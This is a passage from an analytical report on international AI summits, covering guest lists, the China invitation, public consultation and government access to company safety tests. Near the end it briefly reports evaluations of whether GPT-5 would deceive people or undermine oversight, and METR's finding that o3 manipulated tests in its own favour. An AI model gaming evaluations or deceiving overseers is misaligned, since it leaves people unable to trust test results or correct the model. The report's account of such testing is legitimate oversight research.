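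AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Berlin, raised a different objection, about power. It argued that wealthy technologists were already promoting the idea of frontier risk, so governments should have acted as a counterweight instead of promoting it too. This explains why some people distrusted the agenda, but the companies did not all support it. Martin reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, sent its chief AI scientist and its president of global affairs, a former deputy prime minister, who argued for a relatively benign view of the technology.

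*After the Summit* (2023), an academic review, found that the summit had concentrated on longer-term risks rather than known harms and their effects on economies and societies. That is a fair description of the emphasis, but according to the UK government's summary, participants on both days said that current harms needed "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. The narrow scope had postponed the disagreement over current harms, and Clifford admitted afterwards that it was still an open question how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

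### Wider agendas in Paris and New Delhi

Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly before the Paris summit, describe three possible scopes for the series. Bletchley concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, and Seoul added its opportunities. Paris also covered subjects that do not depend on advanced AI, such as the future of work and culture. The French government expected more than 90 countries to attend, over three times as many as at Bletchley.

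A wider agenda gives more groups a claim to attend. If the future of work is on the programme, for example, a host cannot easily dismiss trade unions as irrelevant. But Velasco and colleagues warned that this might also shift the summits from a small group of frontier developers to a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summits into disputes such as the one over how to regulate social media. They questioned whether all these subjects needed coordinated action at a summit.

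India moved further from the original subject in New Delhi by emphasizing how to share the benefits of AI. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) connect the choice of subjects with the choice of host. They find a "glaring absence" of leadership from Global Majority countries in the summits held by the UK, South Korea and France, and regard India's turn as host as a positive sign. They think these countries need to help start such efforts, rather than only being invited to observe or sign a finished text.

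The critics of Bletchley wanted governments to consider more kinds of risk, but the later hosts mainly added other subjects, many of them opportunities. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the closing texts from Paris and New Delhi do not mention wrongful imprisonment or biased insurance decisions. A host that wants to cover societal risks has to put them on the agenda as risks, because a broad theme such as "work" or "impact" can just as easily lead to a discussion of investment.

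### Counting the guests

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees names 120 organisations, not including the UK itself: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. The UK government had planned for about 100 people, and about 150 came.

On these figures, academia and civil society look like the largest group. But the heading combines two groups with different roles, and several organisations are in doubtful places:

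- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed under academia and civil society, is a British government agency that funds research. Clifford was its chair.
- The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, under the same heading, belongs to the African Union, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government.
- Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company that is also listed under industry.
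- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and EleutherAI, which builds and studies open models, were non-profit research groups, but both are listed under industry.

Moving these six and separating academics from civil society gives a different picture.

| Group | Official list | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 46, together with civil society | 24 |
| Civil society | 46, together with academia | 20 |
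| Companies and business bodies | 40 | 39 |
| Governments and bodies they have formed | 34 | 37 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

In the recount, universities, national academies and research institutes count as academia, and think tanks, charities and funders count as civil society. Four organisations could be classed as either civil society or industry, so the figure for civil society lies between 18 and 22. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit with large technology companies among its members, and Concordia AI in Beijing is a social enterprise. Under industry, the Omidyar Group does philanthropic work as well as investing, and Rise Networks is a Nigerian social enterprise.

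Even at the top of this range, civil society was the smallest group, with little more than half as many organisations as business. Clifford had promised a roughly equal split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society representatives, which would have meant about 30 entries each.

The civil society figure also covers very different kinds of organisation. Open Philanthropy, for instance, was a large funder whose grants had supported other guests, including RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so it was not fully independent of them. At least seven of the 20 worked mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, among them the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Five were better known for work on rights, accountability or harms that people already suffer: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for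 Democracy and Technology, and the Mozilla Foundation.

The guest list supports part of Mian's defence, in which he told MPs that the civil society guests did not all belong to one side of the argument about risk. But it includes no trade unions, consumer organisations or patients' organisations. Almost all the civil society organisations were based in the United States or Britain, and none in Africa. Most of those working on societal risks were researchers or advocates, and few were organisations accountable to their own members.

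The business guests were also concentrated by country and company size. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, more than double the number from the UK. Of the 34 that UKTN counted as technology companies, 18 were large, established firms.

This list does not closely follow Clifford's rule that the companies should be those building the most powerful models. It includes Darktrace, a cybersecurity company; Helsing and Palantir, which work for the military; and chip designers such as Arm and Graphcore. The organisers followed the rule much more closely when they invited nine developers to the prime minister's session on the second day. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Because Bletchley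 included companies that did not build frontier models, the lack of a trade union is harder to explain by the summit's narrow subject alone.

Among the 27 governments, three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one was Latin American (Brazil). Six of the EU's 27 member states were on the list. The list is not a perfect record even of governments. It includes New Zealand but not Chile, while Velasco and colleagues name Chile among the participants and leave out New Zealand. The Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen, who attended, wanted to hear more voices from the Global South, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

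In this count, Oxford University and two of its departments take up three entries, and Google and Google DeepMind take up two. Readers also cannot tell from the count who spoke, how senior they were or whether anyone listened. It is still useful for checking a host's claim to balance, provided that someone looks at each organisation instead of relying on the headings.

### The invitation to China

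The UK's most disputed invitation went to the Chinese government. The summit was originally meant for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, but in September 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced that China was invited. The announcement came a week after it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

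Cleverly, quoted in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, said Britain invited China because it could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Sunak likewise thought a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Martin added that leaving China out of the talks would not have slowed its development of AI.

*Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Truss, a former prime minister, had written to Sunak asking him to reconsider the invitation. In the letter, quoted in City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, Truss argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that its attitude to international law meant nobody should expect it to keep to what the summit agreed. Truss also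 cited the government's decision in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the UK's 5G networks.

The government's statements gave Truss some support. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that official strategy called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". The United States, whose policy Britain usually followed closely, had just tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. But the British strategy also left room for cooperation on global public goods. Chatham House added that other governments could learn from China, which had written detailed AI regulations and used AI in ways that illustrated some of the risks.

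Camrose answered the security objection by saying that the summit would deal with safety, not with advances in the technology, which Britain would share only with its allies. He said in City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’* that the purpose was "ensuring the safety of our species". The narrow agenda helped most here, because it allowed the UK to invite a rival without appearing to offer it technology.

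Truss's argument about compliance was fairly weak here because the Declaration creates no formal obligations, so China had little to break. Governments can also compare their understanding of a risk without trusting each other to keep promises. Her argument about China's aims is stronger, because governments with different aims may mean different things by a "safe" model. Clifford told MPs that China's controls on AI models were much stricter than any in the West, partly because a state without freedom of speech has to restrict their output. Such controls may do nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

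The UK included Chinese officials in the first day and in a ministers' meeting on the second day about the planned scientific report. It left them out of the session where Sunak, a group of allied countries and the developers agreed on safety testing. Some news reports treated this as a late disagreement, but Clifford said the organisers had always planned it. He explained that the tests were intrusive and required close cooperation on security, and that Chinese and Western AI companies served customers in "two separate universes".

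The second of these reasons is weaker now because developers in China publish models that people elsewhere can download and run. In its 2026 trial of biological risk, for example, Reflection compared its own model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A testing agreement that covers only Western developers therefore leaves out models that people in Western countries can use.

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available on open-source terms, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Participants who worried about misuse saw open release as one of the main difficulties. Inviting China made this disagreement visible, which is useful if the aim is to find out how much understanding the participants share.

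### Four ways to choose participants

Hosts have so far decided for themselves whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues compare this arrangement with three alternatives.

| Model | How it works | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's choice | The host decides, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Speed; guests who suit the agenda | Continuity; trust, if the choice looks like favouritism |
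| Set criteria | Countries qualify by a published standard, such as their AI development or regulation | Focus; stronger commitment; a clear path for others to join | Breadth; a few powerful countries may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree |
| Core group plus guests | Permanent members attend every time and the host adds others | Continuity with some flexibility | Equality, with possible tension between members and guests |
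| Open to all | Any country can take part | Legitimacy; a wide range of views | Speed and focus; agreements may become weaker |

The best way to choose participants depends on the purpose of the meeting. A small group chosen by set criteria suits negotiations over how to test models, because its members have the expertise and the authority over developers. It is poorly suited to deciding which risks matter most to the world, because most of the people who bear those risks live outside its members' countries.

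Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries that meet criteria such as AI capability, expert talent, regulation or legal authority over leading developers. Major AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would explore how AI can serve the public interest and what it means for society. It would include a wider set of countries, and the host would choose its agenda. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

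This would protect the original subject from hosts who prefer another, while still giving them something of their own to shape. It would also formalise the arrangement used at Bletchley, where a broad meeting on the first day led to a smaller leaders' session on the second. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal could divide AI governance artificially.

The two-track proposal would make the summits less inclusive. The suggested members of Track 1 are 15 countries and the European Union, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which were all on the Bletchley list, would move to Track 2 and have less influence over the main declarations. The two tracks might also leave out harms such as discrimination, because Track 1 is for advanced AI and Track 2 is mainly for opportunities.

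The proposal is weakest on participants who are not governments. Velasco and colleagues consider them somewhat easier to select than countries, because only a handful of companies lead in advanced AI. Two of the paper's 30 authors worked for one of those companies, Google DeepMind. This reasoning holds for companies but not for civil society organisations, which number in the thousands and have no stated place in Track 1. A host that adopted the two tracks would need a separate rule for selecting these organisations. It could, for example, reserve seats for those that represent the people most exposed to each risk on the agenda, and publish the reasons for its choices early enough for others to object.

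## Hearing people who are not in the room

Most people with a stake in AI could not go to Bletchley Park, so the UK government consulted some of them beforehand. It promised in its introduction to the summit that the results of four workshops would "feed directly into the summit planning". Later hosts consulted more people, but civil society organisations still complained that they had little influence on what governments decided.

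### The UK's consultation

The UK government counted 24 events in its summary of the consultation. Four were official workshops with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences; techUK, the technology industry's trade association; and the Royal Society. The government also worked with the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution. Officials held separate meetings with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers attended most of the events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part.

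Clifford also answered questions on X on 2 October, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did so on LinkedIn on 16 October. Anyone in the world could join these sessions, but the government designed its partner events to hear "domestic voices". The general public abroad therefore had little more than these sessions and a livestream of the speeches.

None of the six named partners represents workers, consumers or people harmed by an algorithm. Donelan did host a roundtable with "a cross-section of civil society groups", but the government did not name them in its introduction.

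According to the summary, participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks the summit planned to address. They added others, including deepfakes, financial crime, bias, job losses and autonomous weapons. They supported regulating what AI does instead of particular techniques, and some warned that complex rules would favour large technology companies over start-ups. Some wanted Britain to develop open-source AI, and some wanted the government to publicise the technology's benefits.

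The officials who wrote the summary warned that an entry could represent "significant views from a plurality of participants" or a valuable insight from only one. Participants did not have to support their claims with evidence, and the events did not test whether they agreed, so an entry can't be taken as a majority or consensus view. The summary is useful as a list of concerns, but readers cannot tell how many people held each one or, in most cases, which group they came from. The warning also weakens the finding most convenient for the government, that participants "broadly agreed" with the summit's choice of risks.

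### Whether the consultation changed the agenda

The government made most of its decisions about the summit before or during the consultation.

| Date in 2023 | Consultation | Decisions and announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Formal engagement begins that week | Five objectives |
| 25 September | | Introduction to the summit, with its focus on misuse and loss of control |
| 2 October | Clifford's session on X | |
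| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute workshop | |
| 12 October | British Academy workshop | |
| 16 October | Donelan's session on LinkedIn | Programme, with its eight roundtables |
| 17 October | techUK workshop | |
| 25 October | Royal Society workshop | |
| 26 October | | Sunak's speech, proposing a scientific panel |
| 31 October | Summary of the consultation | List of confirmed attendees |

Only two of the four official workshops took place before the UK government published the programme, and officials had one full working day between the second workshop and publication to use what they had heard. The other two, the techUK and Royal Society workshops, came too late to affect the choice of roundtables, but they could still influence how ministers and chairs prepared for the discussions.

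The roundtable on societal risks is the change most likely to have come from outside, because the government had at first left most of those risks to other forums. Donelan's meeting with civil society may have contributed, as may criticism in the press or pressure from other governments. Officials did not link the roundtable to the consultation in the programme or the summary.

The scientific assessment is another candidate. In the summary, officials wrote that a "synthesised assessment" of the world's evidence would help create a shared understanding, and that the UK would be well placed to lead it. Governments commissioned such an assessment at the summit. But Sunak had already proposed an expert panel five days before the date on the summary. Participants may have given the government the idea, or officials may have chosen to record comments that supported an existing plan. Dated notes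 from each event would help show which happened.

Officials claimed a direct link in only one place, where they wrote that the new AI Safety Institute would explore risks "including those raised across our stakeholder discussions", from bias and disinformation to cyberattacks and biosecurity. But when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

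### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Three organisations coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. The TUC published the full text.

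The letter's signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. The union membership figures do not show how many members knew about the letter or agreed with it.

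The first of the letter's two main complaints was about scope. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about existential risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted governments to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by an algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing. They added that a few large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses.

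They also argued that tackling these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The letter does not explain how, but the idea is plausible in some cases. A regulator that already inspects hiring algorithms has staff, legal powers and experience that it could use on more capable systems. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the necessary safeguards have little in common with employment law.

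The signatories' second complaint was that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that the government had involved civil society selectively. They asked for the communities most exposed to AI harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work afterwards. They did not name an organisation to invite, propose an agenda item or ask for a particular law. This probably made it easier for so many different groups to sign, but it gave the government no specific request to accept or refuse.

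The letter came too late to change the summit much, but a parliamentarian had already asked in June how the government would include civil society, academics and people who had experienced algorithmic harm. In his written answer of 21 June, Camrose mentioned countries, technology companies and researchers. In a later answer, available on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, ministers promised a place for civil society. According to Byline Times (2023), The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, had tried without success to find out what role the technology industry was playing in the summit. Other groups sent suggestions directly. The AI Faith and Civil Society Commission, which brought together religious, humanist and academic representatives, wanted human rights frameworks to be used to hold people accountable for AI harms, and called for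 wider ownership of the technology.

The official guest list appeared the day after the letter. It included the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which had both signed the letter, so the government had not shut out all its critics. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group that had also signed, still described the list as "far from inclusive" in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. The complaint was strongest for trade unions, which were not on the list.

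Some of the civil society guests agreed with the people outside about priorities. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated the first day of the summit, they called for regulation to address "well-established harms". In the text that the Ada Lovelace Institute published, their first step was to enforce existing laws, and they also wanted new rules. The argument about present harms therefore reached Bletchley, but the summit lacked people who could describe those harms from their own work or experience and object when a minister or company misunderstood them.

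### How the government answered

Ministers answered the criticism mainly in Parliament and through the press. Their fullest answer on workers came four days before the letter, in reply to Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former leader of the TUC. She had asked whether the summit would cover automated hiring and dismissal, surveillance at work and discrimination. She had also asked how workers' views would be heard and whether the TUC would be invited.

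Camrose replied that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He said the government took these issues extremely seriously, thanked union representatives for their analysis and promised further contact after the summit. He pointed to existing protections, such as the Equality Act and employment tribunals. He did not say whether the government planned to invite the TUC.

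After the letter, the government still defended a small meeting. In a press release reprinted by the news site NEN, it described the participants as a "small, but focused group", and Donelan said the summit would gather "the right people with the right expertise". Newsio's *Elon Musk set for Downing Street talks with Rishi Sunak today* (2023) reported that she also argued the more hypothetical risks were ones "we shouldn't take lightly". This was a reasonable defence of the summit's subject, but it did not address the request for an equal seat.

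Later that month, an MP asked for the invitation list and the attendance list. The UK government replied that it had "engaged widely" before the summit and referred the MP to the list of organisations that attended. Without the invitation list, outsiders cannot tell which organisations declined and which the government never invited.

Some participants were more sympathetic to the critics. Van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, according to Computer Weekly. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, said people making decisions about AI had to learn to "hear the public" rather than merely consult it.

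### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe, a separate programme of talks and debates, took place in London during the week of the summit, mostly at the British Library. The Hopes and Fears Lab also brought AI experts and members of the public together that week for short, informal conversations about the technology's future.

Connected by Data organised a more demanding exercise, the People's Panel on AI. The organisers used a lottery to recruit 11 people who broadly reflected the population. According to Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the members spent four days watching webcasts from the summit, going to fringe events and questioning experts who had taken part at Bletchley. They then wrote recommendations together, calling for more public education about AI, training to help people adapt to changes at work, and a global body for AI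 that included citizens.

Members of a panel like this learn about a subject and discuss it before they reach a view, unlike most people answering an opinion poll. The panel can show what a varied group of people thinks after hearing the arguments, but 11 people are far too few to estimate what share of the population would agree. The panel's conclusions may also depend on which experts its members meet and how the organisers present the material.

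Davies thinks the panel added depth to the summit's discussions and that its questions helped experts take citizens' concerns into account. Connected by Data ran the panel, so this is an organiser's assessment of its own project. The panel's members needed to follow the summit to form their recommendations, and governments had already agreed the Declaration by then, so the panel could influence only what came next.

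### Paris and New Delhi

France began consulting several months before the Paris summit. In autumn 2024, Sciences Po, the non-profit The Future Society and other partners collected views from more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 expert organisations. The organisers also set up a steering committee and working groups with members from different stakeholder groups.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the committee and working groups had "variable impact", and criticised the restrictions on access to the main summit. Trade unions did better than at Bletchley. The Guardian Nigeria reported in *Trade union rights are key to technological transformation, ITUC insists* that Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, used the summit to argue for protecting workers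 and involving them in decisions.

India created more ways to contribute before the New Delhi summit by setting up working groups and expert engagement groups and accrediting other organisations' events. It also published the working groups' results, so outsiders can compare them with the final declaration, whereas people in Britain had only the government's summary.

The New Delhi summit was also open to the public and recorded 600,000 participants, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026). The turnout shows wide interest, but attending does not necessarily give people a say in the summit's conclusions. Brookings also reported criticism of corporate capture.

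Hickok and colleagues welcomed the additional opportunities for researchers and campaigners from the Global Majority. Their side event in New Delhi brought together more than 400 people from academia, civil society, companies and governments, but they found that these discussions had little connection with the main agenda or the declaration. They wrote that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and that the organisers kept civil society out on the day the Indian prime minister spoke.

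They call this a "participation paradox": hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels, but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They attribute this partly to the summits having no permanent secretariat and no standard method for collecting and combining contributions, so each host starts again and organisations often learn late how they can take part. The four authors work to increase civil society participation, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they also had direct experience of the New Delhi process. A secretariat could make the procedure more predictable, although a host could still ignore the contributions.

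### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate, annual process. The General Assembly set it up by consensus in August 2025 and opened it to every member state, so no host can choose which countries to invite. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, and that more than 1,000 organisations from outside national governments sent representatives.

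Before the session, the co-chairs consulted people online and in person, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The questionnaire asked respondents what would make the Dialogue a success, which themes (up to four) were most urgent and whose voices were missing. Because everyone answered the same questions, the priorities of different groups can be compared, which was impossible with the British summary.

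The main proposal in Davies's submission was a permanent "Citizens' Track" linking the Dialogue to public discussions around the world. Citizens would help review whether governments had kept their commitments, and organisers would report back on how public input had affected the talks. A possible model is the Global Citizens' Assembly, which chose 100 people by lottery for a process linked to the 2025 UN climate conference. Its members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject before making recommendations.

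Even in this much larger consultation, the UN published a draft agenda and structure before everyone had responded, so Davies limited the submission's proposals for 2026 to measures that would fit them. These included space to exhibit the results of earlier public discussions, and video links so that citizens elsewhere could question experts in Geneva.

After the session, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs for trying to include different groups, and wanted the UN to keep holding online and regional consultations. But they found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, and that governments had few opportunities to engage directly with other participants. They asked that people who could not attend, or who attended but did not get to speak, be given a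 way to contribute.

The coalitions also listed points they wanted in the co-chairs' summary of the session, including a call for bans or moratoria on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance. According to CADE, the published summary's recurring themes included protecting human rights and children and closing divides in access to AI. These themes overlap with the coalitions' requests, but many governments use the same general terms. A specific prohibition that first appeared in a civil society submission would be better evidence of influence.

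The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs on 16 October 2026. The coalitions asked the co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting about halfway between the two sessions, and to use it to develop the agenda.

### Signs that a consultation works

A consultation that works lets people contribute before the host fixes the agenda. Connected by Data describes one example, a project on generative AI in schools that the UK Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms, and more than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks. Many of them stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. The department then changed its standards for generative AI products in schools, according to Davies. A summit has to satisfy many governments,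 so its host cannot promise a similar result, but the host can publish a draft agenda, invite comments and show what it changed.

The host should also explain how it selected the people it consulted. A lottery is easy to explain and stops an organiser from choosing only people it agrees with, but a small random group may not include a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm controls, or anyone facial recognition has misidentified. To hear from such people, the host has to seek them out, and it should explain which organisations it approached and why. Others can then point out who is missing while there is still time to invite them.

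Published replies show whether anyone considered the contributions. In September 2025, Connected by Data's *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025) shared the British government's answer to a later open letter. The government had passed the campaigners' request for a meeting to officials, who would contact them to arrange it. Connected by Data warned that a government reshuffle might delay the meeting. A more useful reply would also explain which proposals the government accepted or rejected, and why.

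Groups that write to a government months before a summit may still get no reply. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission wrote to the Irish government in April 2026 about including rights and equality in an international AI summit planned for October. It had received no response by mid-June, according to its *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026).

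Finally, the host or another funder should pay for people who could not otherwise afford to take part. Online sessions reduce travel costs, but they exclude many of the 2.2 billion people who, according to the Global Network Initiative, are offline. Davies recommends funding local organisations that can reach such communities in person. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer people from Global Majority countries will take part in Geneva in 2027 unless organisers make a dedicated effort to include them. Paying for flights and hotels is not enough if visas arrive too late. The coalitions at the UN Dialogue therefore asked for help with visas, clear confirmation for speakers, and at least two weeks' notice of any change to a panel's format.

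## Getting risk information from AI companies

The consultations gave summit hosts plenty of opinions about AI risk. Evidence about the newest models is harder to get, because the companies that build them hold most of the test results and usage records. Governments first asked companies to publish their safety policies, then agreed on a testing plan with them, then got them to sign commitments with a deadline. More recently, some have passed laws.

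### Why companies hold information back

Information about risk is often also a trade secret. How a company trained a model may explain why the model misbehaves, but competitors would also want that information. This leads to disputes and redactions, according to a person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

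Companies withhold some risk information for legal reasons. A company has to protect its customers' data and wants to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. An internal finding that a model is harmful could also become evidence in court. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued OpenAI and Google over claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

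Companies also have safety reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. When a company redacts a passage, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

### Safety policies before Bletchley

The UK began by encouraging companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that this was meant to let others see how the companies were carrying out their existing voluntary commitments and learn from their methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit opened.

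On the same day, the UK government published its own list of good practices under nine headings. Six of these covered measures that many leading companies had already promised in July 2023. One addition was "responsible capability scaling". The government says that under such a policy, a company decides in advance which safeguards each level of risk would require, and prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are not ready.

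Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, then compared the policies of six companies, leaving out Inflection, with the 42 practices on the government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best* gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked each score.

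| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data, because it apparently took the heading to mean users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling, where it was still preparing a policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling, where it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling, where it had not yet published its policy |
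| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing, with no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, and preventing misuse |

A "maybe" earned half marks, so Anthropic could have reached 82% by clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices and possibly meeting the other 15. The researchers graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies did.

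Meta's low score partly reflects a dispute about open models. The government noted in its list that developers who publish their models have less oversight of how people use them, so these developers cannot use many of the methods for preventing misuse. Meta could not have scored well on these practices without changing how it releases models.

The patterns across companies are more useful for a summit than the ranking. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested that the government may have worded that practice too vaguely.

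Another assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, found the government's headings reasonable but said they lacked any request for independent risk assessments or contingency plans. It rated the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI best and Google DeepMind's much worse, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had scored OpenAI and Google DeepMind one percentage point apart. It started from the view that current AI systems already posed unacceptable risks, so it judged the companies largely on how seriously they took those risks.

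At the summit, participants pressed all frontier developers to publish and improve such policies, according to the UK government. But a policy only describes how a company intends to look for dangers, so governments needed test results or access to the model to find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

### The testing agreement of 2 November 2023

On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main developers to discuss testing. The UK government published the outcome as a chair's statement, which lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

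Most of the specific plans in the statement are for governments. They recognised that they have an increasing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries are externally evaluated before and after release. They planned to build public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to develop shared methods. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely and securely.

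The companies acknowledged developers' responsibility to test their models and be transparent. In the statement, no named company promises to give a government access to a particular model. The statement also does not specify how long before release testers should get a model, how much they should be able to see, or whether a bad result should delay the release.

British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. They wrote in the chair's summary of the summit that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and welcomed commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute test models before release. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak presented the agreement as the end of safety testing by developers alone. The companies may well have given such assurances in person, but without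 written terms, outsiders could not check whether they kept them.

The lack of detail soon caused trouble. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. It was even unclear how many companies had made this promise, since the statement lists ten developers. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

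Access later improved, at least at some companies. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing tests of Anthropic's systems by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic values both bodies' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threats to national security, which few companies can match. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams examined whether GPT-5 would deceive people or undermine oversight and whether it could help plan laboratory work, among other things.

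Testers also need enough time. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, but expected that more effort would have produced higher scores on its benchmarks. A rushed test is therefore more reliable for showing that a model has an ability than for ruling one out. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

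### The Seoul commitments

The governments' next attempt had a deadline. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a frontier safety framework, an account of how they would assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models, before the next summit in France. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an online archive of AI policy documents, each company undertook to:

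1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain which safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. follow a set procedure if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release it at all.

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about how they carried it out, and to give reasons if they later changed their approach.

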